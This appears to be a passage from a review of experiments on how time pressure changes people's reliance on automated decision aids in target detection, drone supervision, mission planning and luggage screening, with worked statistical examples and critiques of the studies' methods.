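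Beating the aid is harder, because more than half of the departures must be correct. An individual can do this by luck. Suppose a participant departs from the advice of an aid that is 95% accurate on four of 100 trials, and each departure has a 20% chance of being correct. The participant beats the aid if at least three of the four are correct, which happens about 3% of the time. With only one departure, the chance is 20%.

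Averaging over a group removes most of this luck. If 20 participants each made four such departures, their expected average score would be 2.4 percentage points below the aid's, with a standard error of about 0.4, so the average would almost never exceed the aid's by chance. If each participant departed only once, the average would still be very unlikely to exceed the aid's, and any excess would be a fraction of a point.

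The aid's accuracy can also vary by chance. Some experiments fix the aid's errors in advance, but a program could instead make each verdict wrong with a probability of 5%. Over 100 trials, one participant's aid might then make two errors and another's eight. A participant who accepted every verdict from the aid with two errors would score 98% and appear to beat a "95% reliable" aid by three percentage points. Comparing each participant's score with the accuracy of the verdicts they saw removes this problem.

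"Equaled" can also mislead if it means that a statistical test found no significant difference between the joint score and the aid's, because a small experiment can easily miss a shortfall of two or three points. The average difference and its margin of error would be more informative.

Hurried people could also do better than the aid. Suppose targets are obviously present or obviously absent in 20% of the images, and the aid's errors are spread evenly over easy and hard images. A 95% aid then makes one error on an obvious image in every 100 trials. An operator who corrects that error and otherwise accepts the aid's answers scores 96%. A deadline might encourage this behaviour, because people can still notice an obvious error at a glance but no longer have time for doubtful objections. They would overrule the aid less often, and a larger share of their corrections would be right.

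This would require the aid to make mistakes on images that people find easy, as it may do in an experiment if the researchers choose its errors without regard to the images. Showing that it happened would require knowing how often hurried participants went against the aid and what share of those decisions were correct. In later work, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* found a smaller benefit when targets were easy to find, and neither experiment in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* found any benefit.

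### Did people keep complying without the deadline?

If people learn under a deadline that following a good aid works well, they might keep following it when they have more time. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010) tested this with 72 students at New Mexico State University in *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*. The heuristic in the title is to comply with the aid when time is short. The students searched for targets with a diagnostic aid that was 95% reliable. Each took part in two sessions, in one of four orders.

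| Session 1 | Session 2 | What this order can help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Speeded | Speeded | How people perform when the pressure continues |
| Unspeeded | Speeded | Whether people used to having time change under a deadline |
| Speeded | Unspeeded | Whether compliance continues after the deadline is gone |
| Unspeeded | Unspeeded | How much people improve through practice alone |

Students who began with a speeded session performed equally well in the second session whether or not they were still under time pressure. According to Rice and colleagues, these students had found that complying with the aid improved their performance, and they kept complying even when they had more time to overrule it.

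Comparing the two groups that began with a speeded session shows whether the benefit disappeared when the deadline was removed. A comparison of the speeded–unspeeded and unspeeded–unspeeded groups tests whether the deadline taught people something that practice would not have, because these groups differed only in whether the first session had a deadline.

The groups had only 18 students each, if the 72 students were divided equally. A comparison of two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is nearly one standard deviation. Students who did "just as well" after the deadline was removed could therefore have done moderately better or worse. Still, people who use a 95% reliable aid well would be expected to perform equally with or without a deadline, since better evidence of their own can add so little to the joint score.

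Why they kept complying is less clear. They may have learned that the aid was better than they were, as Rice and colleagues suggest. They may also have formed a habit in the first session and had no reason to break it, or they may have found accepting the verdict easier than searching. All three explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the aid remains 95% reliable, but they predict different behaviour if it gets worse. Someone who has learned how good the aid is should begin to overrule it after noticing more errors, whereas someone acting from habit would carry on. An operator who is 80% accurate unaided and accepts every verdict from an aid whose reliability has dropped to 60% will score 60%, 20 percentage points less than without the aid.

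*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), a later experiment with AI advice, also found that the order of conditions matters. Introducing time pressure changed the behaviour of people who had not worked under it before. Time pressure also increased overreliance, meaning that people accepted more of the AI's wrong advice. This is a reason to measure responses to the aid's errors separately in any study of carry-over, because people using a 95% reliable aid can become worse at catching errors while their overall score improves.

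### Deadlines as training

The retention study suggests that the benefit of a deadline can last into a second session. Deadlines might therefore be useful as training: operators would practise at a fast pace, learn to follow the aid, and then do their real work without the pressure. But the study doesn't show that a deadline is a better way to teach this than telling people how accurate the aid is, or showing them after each trial whether they and the aid were right.

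A direct test would vary only the first session and give every group the same second session, without a deadline. In the first session, one group would work under a deadline and three would have plenty of time. Of those three, one would learn the aid's accuracy and their own, one would get feedback after every trial, and one would get neither. If the deadline group did no better in the second session than the groups with information or feedback, there would be little reason to train people under pressure. The researchers should then make the aid less reliable for everyone, to see which groups notice the change.

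Telling people how reliable an aid is may not be enough to make them use it well. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants knew that the aid was right on 92.3% of trials, but their average accuracy with its help was lower than that. Most of the students in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments preferred their own decisions even after learning that the aid was far better. McGuire and Bernkopf told participants that both AI partners were about 90% reliable, although one was right only 60% of the time. Participants still switched to the better partner's answers more often, so experience with the two partners affected their behaviour.

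People who habitually overrule an aid rarely find out how well they would do by following it. A deadline might have an advantage over information here, because it pushes them to try following the aid, and if they see their scores, they can discover that it works. But a deadline also pushes people to follow a poor aid. Rice's drone study found greater dependence under time pressure and worse performance with unreliable automation, so training by deadline would suit only workplaces where the aid's accuracy is known to be high and stays high.

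### A planning task: more calls, same strategy

The symposium in Dayton, Ohio, where Rice's group presented the drone study also included an experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009). The researchers expected people to use automation more under time pressure to cope with the extra work. Participants had to assign missiles on several ships to a set of missions, and each missile had to have the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. A good plan also covered the high-priority missions, used missiles with a high probability of hitting the target, and favoured ships that were due back in port soon.

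Participants could make the assignments themselves or ask a program for a complete plan. The program's plans always met the warhead and navigation requirements, but it used few other criteria, so its plans were usually not the best available. The researchers told participants this during training. Unlike Rice's aids, the program helped only on request, and participants could improve its plans in small steps instead of having to accept or reverse them.

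Each participant completed two scenarios. One allowed five minutes, which pilot tests had shown to be comfortable. The other began the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the missions' priorities, and participants had 90 seconds to revise their plans. The researchers recruited 18 people, mostly MIT students, but analysed data from only 16 because of software faults. Each participant earned $10, and the best performer also received a $60 gift certificate.

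Boussemart and colleagues sorted the scenarios by whether participants called the automation never, once, or at least twice. The odds of being in a higher category were twice as high in the scenario with time pressure (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). For example, if half of the participants would have called the automation at least once without time pressure, doubling the odds would raise that share to two thirds.

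Time pressure may not explain the extra calls. The new orders made the existing plan obsolete, so participants had to produce two plans in the pressured scenario and only one in the other. Someone who asks for help once per plan would make twice as many calls without feeling rushed. The researchers found no significant difference in calls during the first three and a half minutes, when both scenarios were alike, so one scenario was probably not harder from the start. But this check does not separate the effect of the shorter time from that of the additional plan. Separating them would require another group that received the same change of orders but had five minutes to respond.

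The researchers also recorded mouse actions and looked for three common sequences, which together made up about 85% of all interactions. In two of them, participants browsed and selected items by hand. In the third, they chose a criterion, called the automation and evaluated the result. Time pressure did not significantly change how often any of the three occurred. Participants apparently called the automation somewhat more often but otherwise worked in much the same way. However, the study had 16 participants, most of whom made very few calls, so a moderate change in strategy would have been hard to detect.

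Overall performance did not differ significantly either. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to matter, or that greater use of the automation made up for the harm the pressure did. They did not compare participants' plans with the program's, so the experiment cannot show whether people did better or worse than the automation alone.

Time pressure seems to have kept some participants from using the automation. In interviews afterwards, several said that they should have used it when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. This is less likely to happen when an aid shows its verdict without being asked, as in a typical detection task, because accepting a verdict takes less effort than remembering to request one.

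Other participants refused to use the program. They disliked relying on an unfamiliar algorithm that the researchers had described as imperfect, and most of them said that learning to use it wasn't worth the effort. These people were trying to find the best plan by hand, and they seemed to the researchers to have the most trouble with the new orders. An experienced US Air Force officer, who was used to planning flights with a computer, was content with a "good enough" plan and changed his approach little under pressure.

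The participant with the best score in the pressured scenario trusted the program. After the new orders arrived, he ran it, changed the assignments of two missiles and kept the rest of its plan.

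## Why haste might help, and when it stops helping, 2012–2017

Rice's experiments suggested that hurried people do better with a reliable aid, but did not show why. In 2012, he and David Trafimow, a colleague at New Mexico State University, proposed an explanation in *Time pressure heuristics can improve performance due to increased consistency*. They suggested that when time is short and people simply follow the aid, their answers are more consistent, which raises their scores.

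Someone who would get most of a set of two-choice questions right may sometimes press the wrong key or change an answer for no particular reason. Because most of the answers were right to begin with, a random change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. Such changes pull a good score down towards 50%, and removing them would raise the score without the person learning anything. The same applies to an operator who broadly trusts an aid that is 95% accurate but occasionally overrules it on a whim.

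### Separating inconsistency from a poor strategy

Trafimow and Rice had introduced a way to measure this in 2008, and described it in *Potential performance theory (PPT)* (2009). They divide a person's performance into a strategy and how consistently the person applies it. "Strategy" here covers everything that would recur if the person saw the same cases again, including stable mistakes such as always taking a certain shadow for a weapon. Trafimow (2017) makes the same distinction more generally in *Some Implications of Distinguishing Between Unexplained Variance That Is Systematic or Random*, dividing the variation that an experiment leaves unexplained into variation with unknown but systematic causes and variation that is random.

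Rice, Geels and colleagues (2011) work through the calculation for true-or-false tests in *Our Students Suffer From Both Lack of Knowledge and Consistency*. The calculation works for any task with two possible answers if each participant does the same trials twice.

The first step is to correlate the participant's answers with the correct ones. For a detection task with H hits, M misses, F false alarms and R correct rejections, the correlation is

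φ = (H × R − M × F) / √[(H + M)(F + R)(H + F)(M + R)].

A value of 1 means that every answer was correct, and 0 is chance.

The same formula then gives the consistency, k, which is the trial-by-trial correlation between answers on the first and second passes. Someone who gives identical answers on both passes has a k of 1.

The third step corrects the first correlation for inconsistency:

φ (corrected) = φ / √k.

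This is a standard correction in psychological testing. In the general formula, random error in either of two measures shrinks the correlation between them (Schmidt and Hunter, 1999). The list of correct answers contains no random error, so the correction here uses only the participant's consistency.

Finally, the corrected correlation has to become a score. Rice and Trafimow's method holds two totals fixed, the number of target cases and the number of "target" answers. With N trials, only one number of hits then fits the corrected correlation:

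H (corrected) = {(H + M)(H + F) + φ (corrected) × √[(H + M)(F + R)(H + F)(M + R)]} / N.

The other three counts follow by subtraction. The share of hits and correct rejections in this new table is the potential score, an estimate of what a perfectly consistent version of the same person would achieve. If half the cases contain targets and half the answers are "target", the whole procedure shrinks to

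potential accuracy = 0.5 + (observed accuracy − 0.5) / √k.

### An example with a 95% aid

Suppose an operator sees the same 100 images twice, half of the images contain a target, and an aid that is 95% accurate gives the same verdicts both times. The operator means to accept every verdict but reverses one in ten at random. On average, each pass produces 43 hits, 7 misses, 7 false alarms and 43 correct rejections, or 86% correct. The correlation between the operator's answers and the correct answers is (43 × 43 − 7 × 7) / 2,500 = 0.72.

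The operator gives the same answer on both passes for 82 images (81 where the verdict stood both times and one where it was reversed both times), so k is 0.64 and its square root is 0.8. The corrected correlation is 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.90, and the corrected number of hits is 47.5. The potential accuracy is therefore 95%, exactly what the operator would have scored without the random reversals.

A second operator might also score 86% but overrule the aid on the same images each time. The table compares the two operators and also shows the first under a deadline that cuts the random reversals from 10% to 2%.

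| Operator | Observed accuracy | Consistency (k) | Potential accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses a random 10% of verdicts | 86% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Reverses a random 2% of verdicts | 93.2% | 0.92 | 95% |
| Overrules the same images every time | 86% | 1.00 | 86% |

The deadline raises the first operator's score by about seven points without changing the potential score, so in these terms the whole gain comes from greater consistency. The second operator is already perfectly consistent and can improve only by overruling the aid on different or fewer images.

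### Does consistency explain the gain?

The first operator's improvement can be described as greater consistency or as following the aid more often, which are the same fact here. Departures from the aid's verdicts fell from 10% of trials to 2%, and one in 20 of them was correct, so the identity for joint accuracy also gives 93.2%.

Unlike a count of departures, the method distinguishes between the two operators who score 86%. Anything that stops random reversals would help the first operator, whereas the second needs to learn which images are misleading. But we can't tell from a low k where the randomness comes from. It could come from probability matching, lapses of attention, or an image looking different the second time.

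Haste on its own may also make people less consistent. *The harder the task the more inconsistent the performance* reports three visual search experiments in which researchers added items, lowered the contrast or added background distracters. Performance fell mainly because people became less consistent. Hunt, Rice and colleagues, in *Using Potential Performance Theory to Analyze Systematic and Random Factors*, found almost the same thing when they briefly showed people four to nine dots to count. Potential scores stayed fairly constant until the largest set. A deadline also makes a search harder. If hurried people nevertheless become more consistent, the aid is the likely reason, since people who accept the same verdict on two occasions will answer the same way both times.

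In that case, consistency would be a by-product of dependence. For example, the invented operator from the account of the drone experiment used an aid that was 95% accurate, and accepted 40% of its verdicts unchecked when there was plenty of time and 80% under a deadline. If the choice of which verdicts to check and the errors by eye are both random on each pass, consistency (k) rises from 0.55 to 0.76 under the deadline, even though accuracy by eye falls from 80% to 70%.

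The potential score in this example falls from 98.6% to 95.8%, but both figures are too high. An operator who always gave their more frequent answer to each image would score 95% in both conditions. The conversion to a score assumes a firm "yes" or "no" behind each answer, so it overstates the potential when some answers are close to a coin toss.

The aid also has to give the same verdicts on both passes. If a program generated new errors for the aid each time, an operator who accepted every verdict would repeat only about 90.5% of their answers. With k at 0.81 and φ at 0.90, this operator, who had contributed nothing, would get a potential accuracy of 100%.

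MacDonald and Trafimow (2013), in *A measure of within-participant response consistency*, estimate consistency from a single pass. They tested the method on 29 people who listened for a sound in two blocks of 52 trials, and the estimates accounted for 90.8% of the variation in measured consistency. But their formula is algebraically the square of φ. Putting it into the correction divides φ by itself, so everyone who scores above chance gets a corrected correlation of 1. The estimate can't separate strategy from randomness because it is a restatement of accuracy. As MacDonald and Trafimow show, it grows with the squared distance of accuracy from 50% when the proportions of cases and answers stay fixed. The close fit in their test is less surprising because they matched trials across blocks only by type, so a stable mistake about one particular sound would have counted as random.

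Even with a proper second pass, individual estimates can be unreliable. In the study of true-or-false tests, 346 students each answered 50 questions on one of 13 subjects, then answered them again. Averaged over the subjects, they scored 72% and had a potential of 80%. One algebra student scored 68% with a potential of 100%, which Rice and colleagues take to mean that training in consistency alone could produce a perfect result. But if true and false were evenly split, that potential implies a k of about 0.13, which means the student gave the same answer both times to about 28 of the 50 questions, compared with 25 expected by chance. The standard error of such a correlation is about 0.14. The student may have been brilliant but erratic, but the data are nearly as consistent with a student who was mostly guessing.

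A convincing test of the 2012 explanation would therefore repeat the same images with the same verdicts, and report both how consistently people responded and how often they overruled the aid. If consistency predicted the gain among people who overruled the aid equally often, it would explain part of the gain that dependence does not.

### Easy and hard targets

Whatever keeps hurried people from overruling the aid, haste should help less when they can see for themselves that the aid is wrong. In 2013, Casey Tunstall and Rice varied time pressure and search difficulty in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*. They suggest that following the aid under time pressure helps only when the target is difficult to find. But they report only that haste was "not as beneficial" with easy targets as with difficult ones, so it may still have helped slightly with easy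 targets.

Tunstall, Rice and colleagues (2014) returned to the subject a year later, with three more co-authors, in *Time pressure has limited benefits for human-automation performance*. The two papers have very similar titles and may share data, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmations.

A simple explanation is that the effect of time pressure depends on how accurate operators are without the aid. When a target is hard to find, unhurried operators are mostly wrong when they disagree with a good aid, so a deadline that suppresses their objections does little harm. But unhurried operators catch many of the aid's errors when the target is easy to find, and time pressure may stop them from doing so.

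The signal-detection model from the opening section shows when haste stops helping. Suppose again that an operator shifts the criterion only half as far as a 95% accurate aid warrants, and that the operator's errors are independent of the aid's. If a deadline then makes this operator accept every verdict from the aid, joint accuracy is 95%.

| Unaided accuracy without a deadline | Joint accuracy without a deadline | Change in points when the operator accepts every verdict |
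|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.3% | +1.7 |
| 90% | 95.8% | −0.8 |
| 98% | 99.0% | −4.0 |

The break-even point is an unaided accuracy of about 87.5%, well below the aid's own 95%. An operator can therefore be clearly less accurate than the aid and still do worse by deferring to it completely. The exact figure depends on how well the operator uses the aid. Someone who overrules it more carelessly, or whose errors tend to fall on the same images as the aid's, would benefit from haste even with easier targets.

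Two other explanations would fit Tunstall and Rice's result. With easy targets, people may already score so high that a deadline can improve little. Or the deadline may hardly affect them, because they can find a conspicuous target in a moment and still correct the aid. If haste instead removes people's ability to correct the aid's errors, the deadline should lower the joint score with easy targets and lead people to accept more of the aid's wrong verdicts. Under either of the first two explanations, the score should stay about level.

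### Reliability and time pressure in a drone simulator

In *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure on Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, Liu, Ghatas and colleagues (2017) varied the quality of the aid instead of the difficulty of the target. Twenty-four students at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University supervised a simulated drone that took images at ten points along its route. A recognition program drew red boxes around the vehicles it classified as targets. Participants could accept its selection, correct it before accepting it, or reject it if there was no target. They had five or ten seconds per image, and if they did nothing in that time, the program accepted its own selection.

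The program was 80% reliable in two of the four scenarios and 40% reliable in the other two, and participants didn't know these figures. Meanwhile, they had to deal with intruding aircraft, answer recommendations to change the route and watch a status light. After each scenario they rated their mental workload from 0 to 100 on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire.

| Aid and time limit | Accuracy | Time per image | Workload |
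|---|---|---|---|
| 80% reliable, 10 seconds | 77.8% | 2.84 s | 35.9 |
| 80% reliable, 5 seconds | 85.5% | 2.39 s | 36.9 |
| 40% reliable, 10 seconds | 86.0% | 2.51 s | 32.1 |
| 40% reliable, 5 seconds | 84.9% | 2.38 s | 39.1 |

At first sight, this resembles the drone experiment by Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in which time pressure helped people with a highly reliable aid and hurt those with a poor one. With the better aid, accuracy was almost eight points higher under the shorter time limit, rising from just below the aid's nominal reliability to above it. With the poorer aid, accuracy fell by about one point.

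Liu and colleagues report that time pressure significantly improved accuracy (p = .016) and that reliability had no significant effect, but their published averages don't match those labels. The sum of squares they print for time pressure is the one the averages give for reliability, and vice versa. With the labels swapped, people were significantly more accurate with the less reliable aid (p = .016), and the effect of time pressure was not significant (p = .069). The interaction, which tests whether time pressure helped more with the more reliable aid, still has a p of .070.

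The same swap seems to have happened with the time per image. Liu and colleagues discuss why a poorer aid made people faster, but judging by their averages, the significant effect (p = .001) came from the time limit, with people given five seconds working faster than people given ten.

Participants reached about 85% even with an aid that was wrong more often than right, so they must have done much of the work themselves. Their unaided accuracy was probably close to that figure, which would make even the 80% program no better than its users. That program meets neither part of the definition of a highly reliable aid. The low score with the better aid and ten seconds stands out in the table. Liu and colleagues suggest that having so much time left people insufficiently engaged. Participants may also have checked the program less carefully because it was usually right. But the difference is less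 than one image in ten and could easily be due to chance.

Average times of under three seconds also mean the five-second limit was fairly mild. Some participants may still have run out of time on individual images, and each timeout would have counted as accepting the program's choice. Liu and colleagues did not report how often this happened or how often people deliberately followed the aid, so the experiment measures performance but not dependence.

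Workload ratings were about four points higher on average under time pressure, mostly because of a seven-point difference with the less reliable aid. The p-value was .050, which Liu and colleagues treat as not significant, and with 24 participants the test had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size. Reliability made almost no difference to workload. Among the secondary tasks, only route changes showed a significant effect, an interaction between time pressure and reliability. In the five-second scenarios, participants took 3.07 seconds to answer a route recommendation when the image aid was 80% reliable and 2.57 seconds when it was 40% reliable. In the ten-second scenarios, they answered faster with the more reliable aid. Each scenario included only two route recommendations.

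## Tests in luggage screening and simulated medical images, 2019–2022

Liu and colleagues compared two time limits, which can show whether performance changes but not how it grows with the time available. Liechty's 2019 dissertation at Old Dominion University, *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, used five viewing times, from a quarter of a second to three seconds. Over the next three years, a group at the Technische Universität Berlin published five more experiments on time pressure, four of them with highly reliable aids.

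### Five viewing times

Liechty's participants played airport screeners looking for a knife, always the same one, which was in half of the bags. Each X-ray image stayed on the screen for 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 milliseconds, and participants didn't know in advance how long. A jumble of overlaid bag images then covered the screen for half a second, after which participants had unlimited time to choose "stop" or "pass". They learned after every bag whether they had been right.

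Each participant screened 200 bags without help, 200 with a decision aid and 200 with a spatial aid. The decision aid put a red frame around the image for "stop" or a green one for "pass". The spatial aid drew a yellow circle around the area most likely to contain a knife. It did this on every bag, so the circle did not indicate whether a knife was present. Thirty people worked with aids that were 90% reliable and another thirty with aids that were 60% reliable, and everyone knew the reliability beforehand.

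Liechty then fitted a time-accuracy function, a curve that describes how d′ grows with the viewing time t:

d′ = A × [1 − e^(−(t − I)/R)] when t is greater than I, and 0 before that.

I is the viewing time people need before they do better than chance. R sets how slowly d′ climbs from there, so a small R means a steep curve. A is the level d′ would approach if people could look for as long as they wanted. At a viewing time of I + R, which Liechty calls the processing time, d′ has reached 63% of A.

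An aid could change this curve by lowering R, if it helped people find the knife sooner, or by raising A, if it helped them with bags they would misjudge however long they looked. If people accepted every verdict from a decision aid, the curve would become a flat line at the aid's own d′. The table shows d′ in each case for an invented operator with an I of 100 milliseconds.

| Viewing time | Unaided (A = 2.4, R = 600 ms) | Faster gain (R = 300 ms) | Higher final level (A = 3.0) | Accepts every verdict of a 90% aid |
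|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 2.56 |
| 500 ms | 1.17 | 1.77 | 1.46 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 ms | 1.86 | 2.28 | 2.33 | 2.56 |
| 3,000 ms | 2.38 | 2.40 | 2.98 | 2.56 |

In the experiment with 90% reliable aids, the final level was 2.39 without an aid, 2.62 with the decision aid and 2.98 with the spatial aid. Processing times hardly differed. Liechty compared the conditions using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. The Bayes factor for a difference in final level from the condition without an aid was 5.2 for the spatial aid but only 0.35 for the decision aid, so the decision aid may not have raised the final level. People's average sensitivity over the five viewing times was higher with the decision aid than without it (Bayes factor 8.5).

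More important for the question of dependence, d′ rose with viewing time in much the same way in all three conditions. The decision aid's own d′ was 2.56 at every viewing time, so people who had seen a bag for a quarter of a second could have scored 2.56 by copying the colour of the frame. They must have scored well below that, because their curve climbed towards 2.62 much as the unaided curve climbed towards 2.39. Their shortfall was largest at the shortest viewing time. Having little evidence of their own was apparently not enough to make them defer to an aid that they knew was right nine times out of ten.

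A response deadline might still have a different effect. Liechty's participants had little information but plenty of time to answer, so they could think over an uncertain glimpse and persuade themselves that they had seen a knife. The viewing time also changed unpredictably from bag to bag, so they couldn't settle into copying the frame for a run of brief views.

The aid sensitivity of 2.56 applies only to the decision aid. With that aid, the team's final level, an extrapolation to unlimited viewing, was practically equal to the aid's. Liechty points out that the final level with the spatial aid, 2.98, was well above 2.56, but the spatial aid never indicated whether a bag contained a knife, so it had no verdicts to accept and no score of its own to compare with the team's.

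With the 60% aids, neither the frame nor the circle improved sensitivity. Such an aid has a d′ of only about 0.5, so ignoring it was sensible for anyone who had seen the bag reasonably well. Both sets of curves are based on fairly little data. If the viewing times were equally common, each d′ came from 40 bags, 20 of them with a knife. Liechty could not fit curves for five participants in the first experiment and nine in the second, and excluded them. Several of them had done much better at 250 milliseconds than at longer viewing times, which is hard to explain except as noise.

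### Advice before or after inspection

Rieger and Manzey tested whether time pressure makes people use a good aid better. In the two luggage experiments of *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, people screened bags without an aid, with a highly reliable one or with a less reliable one. Every participant had 4.5 seconds to inspect each X-ray image in one condition and 9 seconds in the other. In Experiment 1, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the bag. In Experiment 2, they inspected the bag first, then saw the advice and made their final decision.

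The shorter inspection time reduced performance both with and without an aid when the advice came first, but only without an aid when the advice came afterwards. Neither experiment found that time pressure improved overall performance, and people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. This contradicts the early result, quoted in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, that hurried operators matched or beat the automation.

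If people combined the two sources of evidence ideally, the order would not matter, because a mildly suspicious bag and a "target" verdict give the same odds whichever comes first. Any effect of order must therefore come from how people search or how they weigh what they find.

Advice given before the search can change how people search. Someone who has just seen a "target" verdict looks for a weapon. If they don't find one in 4.5 seconds, they may conclude that the aid was wrong, when they only ran out of time. By then the aid's verdict is also several seconds old, while their impression of a harmless bag is fresh. With 9 seconds, they search more thoroughly, so finding nothing is better evidence that the bag is harmless.

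If people see the aid's advice after judging a bag themselves, they already know how sure they are and can rely on the aid only for doubtful bags. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that operators keep their own answer when they are sure and accept the aid's answer otherwise, and that the aid is equally accurate in both cases.

| | 9 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
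| Bags the operator is sure about | 60% | 40% |
| Operator's accuracy when sure | 90% | 90% |
| Operator's accuracy when unsure | 65% | 57% |
| Accuracy without an aid | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy with a 95% aid | 92% | 93% |
| Accuracy with a 75% aid | 84% | 81% |

Time pressure lowers this operator's score by ten points without an aid, by three points with the poor aid and not at all with the good one. A small experiment could easily miss the three-point loss, so these results are close to the pattern in Experiment 2. With the 95% aid, the operator still scores below 95% at either speed, because 90% accuracy isn't high enough to justify overruling such an aid, however confident the operator feels.

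In this example, dependence rises from 40% of the bags being decided by the aid when there is plenty of time to 60% under pressure. Experiment 2 may have worked similarly, since a team that keeps its score while the person's own evidence gets worse is probably getting more from the aid. If so, its result supports the claim that time pressure can raise dependence and counts against the claim that the joint score reaches the aid's.

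These results don't show that advice should always come last, because the two orders were tested in separate experiments, with different participants and perhaps other differences. A clear loss in one experiment and none in the other doesn't establish that the two losses differ, especially if the second experiment could have missed a small one. A stronger test would randomly assign people to see the advice first or last and directly compare their losses under time pressure. Advice that comes last also gives aided people a second moment to think before they commit themselves, which unaided people may not get.

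### Searching bags through a small window

The experiment by Rieger and colleagues, described at the start of the report, used a response deadline instead of a limit on inspection. Of the 45 participants, all novices, 21 had five seconds per bag and 24 had ten. Everyone screened 120 bags with the aid and 120 without it. The aid was 85% reliable, which the researchers considered similar to the reliability of systems then in use at airports.

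The next table averages each group's scores over the aided and unaided bags. A negative criterion again means a readiness to answer "target".

| | Five-second group | Ten-second group | Aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 90.4% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 1.96 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Criterion | −0.048 | −0.244 | −0.564 |
| Response time | 3.2 s | 4.8 s | – |

The five-second group was clearly less accurate and less sensitive. Most of the extra errors were missed weapons, which rose by 9.4 percentage points, while false alarms rose by 4.0 points. Overall, people performed slightly worse with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

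In the published averages, the aid hurt performance by raising people's false-alarm rate, from about 13% without it to about 17% with it. They found about 90% of the weapons either way. Of the 30 bags with a weapon in each block, people using the aid missed three on average and the aid missed only one, so they must have overruled at least two of its correct "target" verdicts per block. But they also rejected about three or more of its eight false alarms, which is why their joint accuracy was a little above the aid's 85%.

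If the aid lowered both groups' accuracy by the same two percentage points, the unhurried participants were right on about 89% of the aided bags and the hurried ones on about 83%. Time pressure would then have moved the joint accuracy of participants and aid from above the aid's own accuracy to below it, the opposite of what Rice and Keller described. These figures are estimates, and they depend on an aid that was only about as accurate as its users.

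### Was there more dependence under pressure?

Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that the five-second group depended more on the aid. They looked for signs that the aid affected the two groups' accuracy, sensitivity, criterion, response time or search differently, and found none. They didn't compare how often the groups followed the aid's verdicts.

Accuracy was unlikely to reveal a difference because, by the same estimate as before, the hurried participants were right on about 85% of bags without the aid, and the aid was equally accurate. Someone who replaces their own answers with those of an equally accurate aid makes about the same number of errors, though not the same ones.

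The criterion is more informative because this aid signaled "target" so readily that anyone who followed it closely would have ended up with a criterion near −0.564. The aid shifted the average criterion in that direction, from −0.101 to −0.204. If the hurried participants had followed the aid much more closely, their criterion should have shifted more, but there was no sign of that (p = .58). With just over 20 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a moderate increase in dependence.

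Unanswered bags counted as "no target", which complicates the comparison. They make a group look more cautious about reporting weapons and add to its misses, even if nobody made a decision. The response-time analysis kept only correct answers given between 0.75 and 9.25 seconds, which made up 73.7% of all trials. People were right on about 87% of trials, so roughly one trial in eight counted as correct although the answer was missing, extremely fast or very late. Some of the extra misses under time pressure may therefore have come from people who were still searching when time ran out.

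The researchers also excluded three people from the five-second group and nobody from the ten-second group. In the second half of the experiment, these three either didn't respond or answered without uncovering any part of the image. If they had the aid in that half, those who answered without searching may have been depending on it completely, and excluding them would make the group look less dependent on it than it was.

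Time pressure made participants rely more on a pattern they had picked up from the bags, but apparently did not make them rely more on the coloured dot. In 70% of the bags that contained a weapon, it was in the same quarter of the image. Hurried participants were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere, while unhurried participants were equally accurate in both cases.

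### Three explanations for the missing effect

Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments put people under much greater pressure, which may have forced them to depend on the aid. But their own five-second limit still cut off a typical search of a bag without a weapon, because people in the ten-second group took about 6.5 seconds to answer correctly that there was none. The five-second group uncovered the image faster (14.7% of it per second, against 11.3%) and gave up sooner when they found nothing.

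But people could still search for several seconds and form an opinion. With one second, they might have had no opinion to compare with the aid's cue, and would have had to guess or follow the dot. The closest test is Liechty's, which showed images for a quarter of a second, and people there did not simply follow the frame. They had unlimited time to answer, though, so none of these experiments combined a very brief view with pressure to answer quickly.

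The second explanation is that the aid was only moderately reliable. People doubted its "target" verdicts with good reason, because only 78% of them were right. The table gives the chance that there is a weapon after a "target" verdict and a search that has found nothing so far, which indicates how thoroughly someone should search before overruling the verdict. This assumes that a weapon is equally likely to be anywhere in the image and that nobody overlooks it once they have uncovered it. The last column is for an aid that is 95% accurate both on bags with a weapon and on bags without one, when half of the bags have one.

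| Share of image searched | Aid in the luggage experiment | 95% aid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 95% |
| 50% | 64% | 90% |
| 80% | 42% | 79% |
| 90% | 27% | 66% |
| 95% | 15% | 49% |

After a "target" verdict from the luggage aid, "no target" becomes the better answer once a person has searched about 72% of the image and found nothing. With the 95% aid, the figure is about 95%. If people overlook one weapon in ten even after uncovering it, searching the whole image isn't enough with the 95% aid, because the chance of a weapon is still 66% after a fruitless full search. Searching most of the bag and answering "no target" if nothing turns up can thus be reasonable with an 85% aid but reduce accuracy with a 95% one.

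Rieger and colleagues' third explanation is that the task was fairly easy. The weapons lay at easy angles with little on top of them, and people were more accurate without the aid than with it. They call it "functional" not to depend too much on such an aid. This explains why following the aid more would not have helped the ten-second group. It is a weaker explanation for the five-second group, whose own sensitivity had dropped below the aid's and who could have gained from following it more.

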